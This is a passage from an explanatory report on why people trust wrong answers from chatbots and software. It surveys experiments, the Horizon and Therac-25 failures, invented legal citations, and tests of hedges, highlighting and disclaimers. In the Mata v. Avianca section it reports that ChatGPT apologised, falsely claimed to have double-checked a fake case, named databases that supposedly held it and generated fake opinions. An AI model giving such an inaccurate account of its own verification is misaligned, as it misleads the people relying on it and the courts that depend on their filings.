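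Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. This group solved 64.2 per cent of problems correctly without the chatbot, but only 45.5 per cent when the chatbot was set to be wrong. They received the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one helped. In another experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit on each problem. The limit lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

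The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted AI, to compare their stated trust with their behaviour. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. If someone with average trust who opened the chatbot had an 80 per cent chance of following its wrong answer, the chance would be about 93 per cent for someone one standard deviation above the average and about 54 per cent for someone one below it.

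People who say they distrust AI are therefore less likely to follow its wrong answers, but someone with fairly low trust would still follow one about half the time. Participants answered the trust questions after the problems, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge a chatbot's answer can also choose not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total to test whether people still make that choice when a chatbot offers them an answer.

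All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

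In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without the chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. The chatbot had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored wrong answers. This time, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without the chatbot and 3 per cent with it.

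These participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they may have copied the chatbot's suggestion without believing it. In the next three experiments, Studies 2, 3 and 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of this rule on every question. Study 4 also displayed the chatbot's answer automatically instead of on request.

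| Experiment | Declined to answer, without → with AI | Answered correctly, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

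People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right. The chatbot must therefore have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right, and led others to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above one half. In Study 3, participants with money at stake and access to the chatbot got 16 per cent of the questions right, got 76 per cent wrong and declined the other 8 per cent. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six questions. Participants without the chatbot got 27 per cent right and 32 per cent wrong, and lost about 3 cents over the six questions. The chatbot group's loss was large relative to the basic payment for taking part, which was 30 pence.

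People copying answers they didn't believe can't explain all of this. In Study 2, the researchers asked people after each question how confident they were in their answer, from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without the chatbot reported an average of 29.6 and got 28 per cent of the questions right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with the chatbot reported an average of 75.9 and got 10 per cent right.

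Money did make people more careful. In Study 3, they consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to the chatbot would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they didn't find this in any of the three studies. The sums were small, and larger ones might have a stronger effect.

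People's reliance on the model could have been sensible delegation even though its advice was usually wrong. The researchers argue that the wrong answers rule this out, but whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what people could reasonably expect, and participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, every model failed the question about Monica's vehicle, but they were often right on the other questions. Somebody used to those models might reasonably have expected a correct answer about a turtle's colour.

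The experiments show that people didn't recognise the questions as ones on which a chatbot was likely to fail. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether using a chatbot that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. In that case, giving an answer instead would often be an improvement. They also didn't record whether participants who rejected the chatbot's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

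### Whether users question finished-looking work

Outside experiments, researchers don't plant mistakes, and they usually have only partial records of what people did. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines such records from 9,830 conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. "Fluency" here means skill at using AI, not smooth writing. Anthropic used a Claude model to record whether the user in each conversation did any of 11 things the company regards as signs of this skill, such as checking a fact.

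In 12.3 per cent of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these conversations, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (14.5). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

One of Anthropic's explanations is that users treat work as finished when it looks finished. This would fit the experiments in which an answer's style affected how much people believed it, but Anthropic didn't vary how polished the work looked. Its other explanations are at least as plausible. Someone designing a menu for an app has few facts to check and can test the menu by clicking on it. The conversation wouldn't show that test, so a developer who trusts AI only after verifying its work could run every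 line of code and still look uncritical in these data.

Anthropic also didn't determine whether Claude's work was right, so the figures can't distinguish over-reliance from cases where users left a document unchallenged and it was correct.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined its work over several messages as in those where they didn't. Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation. But noticing a fault could just as well be what leads users to send more messages. Anthropic warns that its findings are correlations and that its sample probably leans towards early adopters.

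### How people can distrust a chatbot and follow it anyway

The surveys and the experiments involved different people. The developers surveyed were answering questions about their own field, where they can often run a test, while most participants in the experiments were solving puzzles or recalling films, with no expertise to draw on. The sceptical developers might have rejected more of the wrong answers, as participants with low trust did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. To find out, researchers could ask developers how far they trust AI, wait some weeks until the questionnaire is no longer fresh in their minds, and then record what they do with errors planted in their own work.

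A general attitude also differs from a decision about one answer. Suppose a chatbot gets seven out of ten questions right, and a user gets four right alone and can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. The user might well say in a survey that they don't trust its accuracy, since three errors in ten is a lot. But without checking, they do best by following it every time, which gets them seven right instead of four. They would then follow 100 per cent of its wrong answers. Declining wouldn't help under the payment rule in the film experiments either, because seven gains and three losses of 10 cents leave a profit of 40 cents.

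So people who follow wrong answers aren't necessarily contradicting what they say about AI in general. In the film experiments, they probably went wrong by assuming that the chatbot was about as reliable on obscure visual details as on better-known facts. Lee and See would call this trust with low specificity.

Checking also takes time, and people may reasonably skip it when little is at stake. If p is the chance that an answer contains an error the check would catch, L is what the error would cost later and c is what the check costs now, then checking pays when

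p × L > c

A developer might think a short script has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error that would take 20 minutes to fix later. The expected loss is 2 minutes, so a 5-minute check isn't worth it. If the error could take three hours to fix, the expected loss is 18 minutes and the check is worth doing. A developer who distrusts AI code but doesn't always check it may be making roughly this calculation. The experiments provide limited support for this explanation, since people relied on wrong answers less when mistakes cost them money.

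The calculation goes wrong if people underestimate either p or L. The Decoder reports that most developers in the 2025 survey spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected, which suggests that some underestimate L. The confidence ratings from the film questions suggest that people can also badly underestimate p. Someone could truthfully say in a survey that chatbots often make things up, then see a specific, plausible answer and think it almost certainly correct. Their stated distrust would then do little to protect them, because they wouldn't be applying it to the answer they were reading. Neither experiment tested this directly, because the researchers didn't ask people beforehand how often they thought chatbots were wrong.

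The experiments also contained far more errors than most people meet in ordinary use. Researchers need many wrong answers to measure how people respond to them, but the results then say little about how often people are misled. If people follow right and wrong answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on the chatbot:

| Out of 1,000 answers consulted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
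|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right 50% of the time | about 464 | about 399 | 46% |
| Chatbot right 95% of the time | about 881 | about 40 | 4% |

The acceptance rates would probably also change. People who have seen hundreds of right answers may check less and accept even more of the wrong ones. But many everyday errors are less tempting than the obvious answer to a trick question, and people might reject more of those.

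## Recorded failures of trust in ordinary software and in chatbots

Courts and accident investigators have recorded many cases in which people trusted a system that was wrong. Some of these errors sent people to prison or killed them. Two of the best-known cases, the British Post Office's Horizon system and the Therac-25 radiation machine, involved conventional programs that an engineer could have read line by line.

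### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, entered every sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

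Some of the shortages existed only in Horizon. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, the High Court examined a fault that had appeared in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and the screen didn't change when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. The books then showed £32,000 when the branch had received only £8,000, which created a false shortage of £24,000.

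Another fault, in 2010, removed discrepancies from the screens of about 60 branches but left them in the Post Office's central records. Notes from a meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff include a warning that news of the fault could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" for later shortages.

Earlier courts had mostly accepted Horizon's figures. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortage of about £25,000 at his branch in Bridlington. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, blamed the software. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly, and Castleton had to pay the shortage and £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

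Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption favoured the Post Office. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change and began prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence in the year it took effect.

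According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the software must then prove that it was. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults in their records. A subpostmaster could insist that the missing £24,000 had never existed, but to support this she needed a log of what Horizon had done each time she pressed a key.

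According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise was a good reason to check Horizon, but it didn't prove the system was faulty, because a more accurate accounting system would also have caught more thieves. Parliament quashed the convictions by law in May 2024.

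Fujitsu's engineers could read Horizon's code, and they kept a log of known errors. They could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, a firm of independent investigators, in 2015. The Post Office also spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

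### Reform of the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the presumption. One option was to make prosecutors prove that software was working before a court accepted its output. The ministry wanted any change to cover only evidence that software, including AI, generates, and not evidence that a device merely records. A shortage calculated by Horizon would be covered, but a text message stored on a phone probably wouldn't.

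Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who had long asked for reform, wanted a group of experts to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers.

According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry noted that a stricter rule could slow down prosecutions that involve a lot of digital evidence, and wouldn't stop anyone from deliberately withholding evidence, as happened in the Post Office cases. The call for evidence ended in April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as closed, with no published outcome, so the presumption apparently still stood.

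### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. At least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients directly with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the target in its path. Earlier models had electrical and mechanical safeguards that stopped the strong beam from firing without the target in place. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left most of this job to software.

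In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within a few seconds. One part of the program had already read the "x" and missed the correction because it was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. Another part read the "e" and moved the target away, so the patient received the strong beam with no target in its path. This was a race condition, like the example of the two customers buying the last kettle, because the result depended on whether the operator finished her correction before the magnets were ready.

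The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to such interruptions and could resume the treatment with one key, so she pressed it and the machine fired again. The doctor had prescribed a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, and the patient died five months later.

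The hospitals had heard little that would make them suspicious. One operator recalled hearing that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The machine also often stopped for minor faults that harmed nobody. After the accident in Tyler, AECL told the hospital that it knew of no overdoses, although a patient in Ontario had received one the year before.

AECL's own confidence in the Therac-25 came largely from the good safety record of earlier models, parts of whose software it reused. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware safeguards prevented overdoses. The earlier models'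 record was evidence for the software and the safeguards together, and AECL had removed many of those safeguards from the Therac-25.

Only AECL could read the program, which one person had written with very little documentation. When hospitals later asked for the source code, the company refused. The hospitals could still experiment with the machine, though. The Tyler hospital's physicist and the operator practised her typing until they could produce Malfunction 54 whenever they wanted. AECL's engineers reproduced the error only after the physicist told them the typing had to be fast. Subpostmasters couldn't test Horizon this way, because they couldn't rerun last week's transactions on a copy of it.

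### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. It was the first case of its kind to become well known, but Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a few slightly earlier rulings, including one from May 2023 about a man in Western Australia who represented himself.

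The lawyer who did the research had limited access to federal decisions through his firm's subscription. He told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for a "super search engine" and hadn't realised it could invent cases. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. The answer was yes, and a further reply contained an apology for the confusion, a claim to have double-checked, and the names of two legal databases that supposedly contained the case.

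When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, his side gave the court what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, finding that they had acted in bad faith because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them.

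Castel also read one of the invented decisions and called its legal analysis "gibberish". The decision began with a claim about a passenger's death, then switched to a claim by a man who had missed his flight. A lawyer who read it carefully should have noticed the inconsistency.

In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database of court cases involving material invented by AI. He normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough. The total had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that such cases appeared two or three times a month before he started the database and about five times a day a year later.

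The number has since begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

The evidence on whether newer models invent fewer citations is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, of 20 models released up to late 2026, in which the newest models almost never cited academic sources that didn't exist. Both results could be right, since GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and the newest models came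 later.

Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or making mistakes that are harder to see. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes a company's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent real cases wrongly described and 20 per cent false quotations. Searching for a case's name can reveal that it doesn't exist, but somebody has to read the case to find a wrong description. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count could fall faster than the errors. The figures for recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

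### Who files them

Most of the people who file invented citations have no lawyer. Legal Reader puts their share of the American cases at 60 per cent. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). People without a lawyer account for 64 per cent of these and lawyers for 18 per cent. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

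In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a study of 114 American cases up to October 2025, Pfefferkorn found that 90 per cent of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were lawyers working alone. These lawyers have less help, which might make them more likely to skip a check. But most American practices are small, so small firms would appear often even if they were no more careless than large ones.

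The guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The precedent reportedly came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone who has used a search engine for 20 years to find real pages could easily trust such an answer as much as those pages.

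### A government report with invented references

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that the title sounded preposterous.

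The corrected version disclosed the use of a language model and dropped a false quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000, according to press coverage quoted by Willison (2025). The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, Hale (2026) describes a similar case, in which the report with the invented material was itself about AI.

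Rudge recognised the false reference because he knew the field. A civil servant who didn't would have seen an author, a title and a year in the usual format. The public record doesn't show who at Deloitte was supposed to check the references, or whether anyone read them before the report went out.

### Causes on record and causes inferred

The table compares the cases by four possible causes of misplaced trust. "Documented" means a court, an investigator or the people involved described the cause, and "inferred" means the cause fits the facts but nobody established it.

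| Case | Authority of the computer | Ease of reading | Lack of time | No means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Documented | No sign | No sign | Documented |
| Therac-25 | Documented | No sign | No sign | Documented |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Documented | Inferred | Not known | Partly documented |
| Deloitte's report | Not known | Inferred | Not known | Unlikely |
| Other lawyers | Documented for many | Inferred | Documented for some | Partly documented |
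| People without a lawyer | Documented for some | Inferred | Not known | Documented |

People trusted Horizon and the Therac-25 because a court, an employer or a manufacturer told them to, and because the systems seemed to work most of the time. Fluent language played no part, since Horizon produced columns of figures and the Therac-25 displayed terse error messages such as "Malfunction 54". The trust came through institutions, and in both cases the institution had information about faults that it didn't pass on.

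The lawyer in *Mata* also trusted ChatGPT partly because it was a computer, since he thought he was searching a collection of real cases. Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. This misunderstanding resembles the favourable half of the machine heuristic, in which people expect machines to be exact. Police forces may soon face the same problem. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* reports on a British pilot project in which AI will summarise digital evidence, and quotes a criminal lawyer who fears a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed output as neutral.

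In the table, ease of reading is only an inferred cause of misplaced trust. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) asserts that chatbots encourage people to assume polished answers are correct, which fits the experiments on stated confidence and length. But the court records seldom show whether a lawyer believed a citation because it read well or never looked at it closely. If nobody read Deloitte's references before the report went out, their style can't have persuaded anyone. The format of the citations may have mattered more than the prose, because an invented case with a volume number, a page number and a year looks as if somebody has checked it.

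It is equally hard to establish that human-like language caused the misplaced trust. The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT to vouch for its own answer, as he might have asked a junior colleague, and it replied with an apology and a claim to have double-checked. These human-like cues may have reassured him, but he might have accepted a plain "yes" just as readily, and he explained his mistake to the court by comparing ChatGPT to a search engine.

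Lack of time is better documented, though mostly by the people who made the mistakes. Pfefferkorn mentions lawyers who blamed heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives. These accounts are plausible, but lawyers have good reason to offer such excuses to a judge who may fine them for citing an invented case. The same caution applies to lawyers who say they didn't know chatbots invent cases, especially after three years of news stories about it.

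People without a lawyer often had no practical way to check a chatbot's citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can fabricate cases. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* adds that many American court opinions are available only behind paywalls, and some aren't available even there. Somebody who searches for an invented case and finds nothing may therefore assume that it is behind a paywall. GPT-5 caught only 18.2 per cent of wrong page references when checking citations, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

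A litigant who doubts a citation can ask a library about it or leave it out. Subpostmasters were in a worse position, because the organisation prosecuting them held the information they needed.

### What case records can and cannot show

A well-investigated case can prove that a failure happens and explain how. The accidents in Tyler showed that the Therac-25 could overdose patients, however many it had treated safely. Any other program that ignores a correction made at the wrong moment could fail in the same way.

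Recorded failures can't show how often something fails, because they leave out the times it worked. Suppose people use chatbots for 100,000 court filings in one year, and 1 per cent contain invented citations that a court notices. A database of these cases would gain 1,000 entries. If use tripled the next year and the rate halved, it would gain 1,500, and chatbots would look more dangerous even though each use had become safer.

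These records also contain only the failures that somebody noticed. Invented citations are unusually easy to catch, since opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look them up. Bad advice from a chatbot about whether to sue at all may never reach a court. The Horizon convictions stood for years before anyone could prove what had caused the shortages, so a count of proven software errors made in 2005 would have missed nearly all of them.

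For the same reasons, we can't tell from these cases whether people trust ordinary software or chatbots more unwisely. Horizon did far more harm than any invented citation on record, but it did the accounts for thousands of branches over many years. People remember it because it went so badly wrong, and nobody keeps a database of spreadsheets that worked.

To measure a rate, researchers have to examine documents without errors too. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes how a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined 500,000 scientific papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. Software compared 21.6 million references with publication databases and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers as suspicious. Two experts checked a random sample of 400 and confirmed that 85.8 per cent were fictitious.

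The share of papers with a suspicious reference rose from 6.3 in 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026. This rate is much better evidence of growth than a list of scandals because it accounts for the number of papers. But the researchers couldn't show that AI had produced every false reference, since authors make mistakes too.

It is also a rate per paper, not per use of a chatbot. Suppose chatbots produced all the suspicious references. If one author in ten used a chatbot to produce references, a rate of 23 in 10,000 papers would mean that about 2.3 per cent of those authors' papers contained a suspicious reference. If half of all authors did, it would be about 0.5 per cent.

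## Tests of measures against misplaced confidence

Case records seldom show why someone believed a wrong answer, but researchers can test a suspected cause by changing it and counting how many wrong answers people still accept. If confident wording misleads people, they should accept fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that sounds less sure. If human-like wording misleads them, a plainer style should have the same effect.

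A successful measure doesn't prove that the suspected cause was the real one. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. A failed measure doesn't rule the cause out either, since people may not have noticed the change. Any measure that makes people doubt a chatbot will also lead them to reject some right answers. If the chatbot is usually right, those rejections can do more harm than the errors the measure prevents.

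### Stated uncertainty

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from "AI System A", a made-up search engine. The researchers took its answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, choosing four that were right and four that were wrong.

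One of the three AI groups saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half of the answers began instead with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

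| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with the plain answers. The impersonal hedge changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. People without AI did best, mainly because the system was wrong half the time and people without it looked things up. They reported searching the web for about 93 per cent of the questions, compared with 19 per cent in the group with plain AI answers.

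The hedge seems to have helped partly by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching for themselves for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the unhedged ones. This may be why expressions of doubt improved scores here but not in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants had nothing else to consult.

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. This shows what the hedge cost when the system was right.

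| Participants who answered correctly | "I'm not sure" group, without → with hedge | "It's not clear" group, without → with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was right | 92.2% → 89.2% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| When the system was wrong | 43.6% → 52.0% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

The first-person hedge lost 3.0 percentage points on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones. If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedge raises accuracy overall when

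8.4w > 3.0(1 − w), so w > 0.26

The same calculation for the impersonal hedge gives w > 0.43. Both results are rough, because the analysis was exploratory and each percentage rests on only about 190 answers. If a chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time and hedged at random, 1,000 first-person hedges would lead people to miss about 29 right answers and avoid about four wrong ones. For the hedges to help overall, developers would have to put them on answers that are likely to be wrong.

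Kim and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which the confidence and doubt that language models expressed in words matched their accuracy poorly, and the models were often overconfident. Those results are too old to show how well a current model's "I'm not sure" matches its errors.

Another problem is that a model may express doubt in one run and not in the next. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to 14 commercial services offering seven models. Each request asked whether a manufacturer's documents met a requirement, and the model had to choose "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". For a requirement about the number of blood glucose meters and measurements in a study, Claude Opus 5.5 chose "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times in five runs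 on the same day.

Twelve of the 14 services changed their label for at least one of 70 requests when it was repeated, so someone who asked only once could easily have got a firm verdict and no sign of doubt. Suzuki measured only whether the answers repeated, so the experiment can't show whether "Cannot determine" appeared where the models were most likely to be wrong. A user could run each request five times and treat disagreement as a warning, but this costs five times as much and misses any error that the model repeats.

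### Whether the warning needs the word "I"

Kim and colleagues found that a hedge can help, but their experiment doesn't establish that it needs the word "I", which critics of human-like chatbots often want developers to remove. The first-person hedge worked best, but the researchers found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two hedged groups directly. On the hedged answers themselves, the impersonal wording reduced agreement more, from 84.7 to 70.9 per cent, compared with a fall from 79.5 to 73.4 per cent for "I'm not sure".

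The first-person hedge did not make the system seem more human either. Participants who saw the hedge rated the system 3.00 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.07 among those who saw plain answers.

"I'm not sure" suggests that the system may have missed something, while "It's not clear" suggests that the evidence is mixed. When asked why the system had expressed doubt, 20.7 per cent of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent of the other group. "It's not clear" is misleading if doctors know whether two drugs are safe together but the model can't answer reliably. A developer who wants to avoid "I" could write "This system may have the wrong answer", though this experiment didn't test that wording.

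People who saw the first-person hedge were also less keen to use the system, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for plain answers. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to leave the hedge out, even if it would help people answer correctly.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

Readers can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which part to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tried marking individual numbers. They first ran an experiment on how people using AI search coped when it was wrong.

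In one experiment, 90 people chose cars for an imaginary delivery firm. In each of five pairs, the better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5 that gave written answers without links. The AI users took an average of 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 minutes for the others. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

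The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with the seats folded down. Of the AI users, 47 per cent chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those using ordinary search. All 51 AI users chose the car that the tool's answers favoured, and nobody who got a wrong answer tried again. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable.

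This tool always gave the same answer to the same query. Of the 30 people who queried it only once for the fifth pair, 23 got a wrong answer and seven got a right one. Most of the 23 had pasted in the researchers' question, while the seven had tended to reword it. The tool's consistency did not protect these people from error, because everyone who pasted in the question got the same wrong answer.

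For the second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers switched to GPT-3 because they needed its probabilities. Software coloured a measurement red if the model had given the number a probability of 50 per cent or less. One group saw only these red marks, another also saw green marks on numbers with a higher probability, and a third saw plain text. On the pair the researchers had designed to go wrong, 26 per cent of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of the red-only group and 58 per cent of the group that saw both colours.

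The highlighting worked by making people ask the tool again. Among those who began by asking it for the full comparison, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, where it was wrong. This is much better than a general loss of trust, because people made most of the extra checks where they were needed, though about half still didn't check the wrong answer.

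The conditions of the experiment favoured the marks. The researchers had supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult pair, so anyone who asked again could get the right number. A real model might repeat its mistake. They had also arranged for the mistake to have a low probability. If a model gives a wrong number a high probability, the software will colour that number green, which could make the reader more confident in it.

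Probability is also an imperfect guide to truth. A model may divide its probability among several correct phrasings, so each gets less than half. Spatharioti and colleagues reduced this problem by marking only numbers. They mention an earlier experiment with programmers in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code that the model gave a low probability.

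The main drawback of the marks was the extra time they took. People made more queries and spent longer on the difficult pair. They also rated the tool's reliability and their experience slightly lower with the marks, but the differences were not significant. Someone who checks every red number will lose some of the time that AI search saved, and will sometimes check a number that was right.

### Standing disclaimers

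Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. This is the easiest measure to add, but it seems to do very little. In the sunscreen experiment described earlier, a notice about the chatbot's data had no significant effect on trust. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful.

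This failure is fairly informative because the sample was large enough to give a 92 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about. Over half of the participants wrongly answered a question about what the notice had told them about the chatbot's data, so many had probably ignored it. But the results were much the same among those who answered correctly. A warning icon alone also didn't lower trust in false health advice in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

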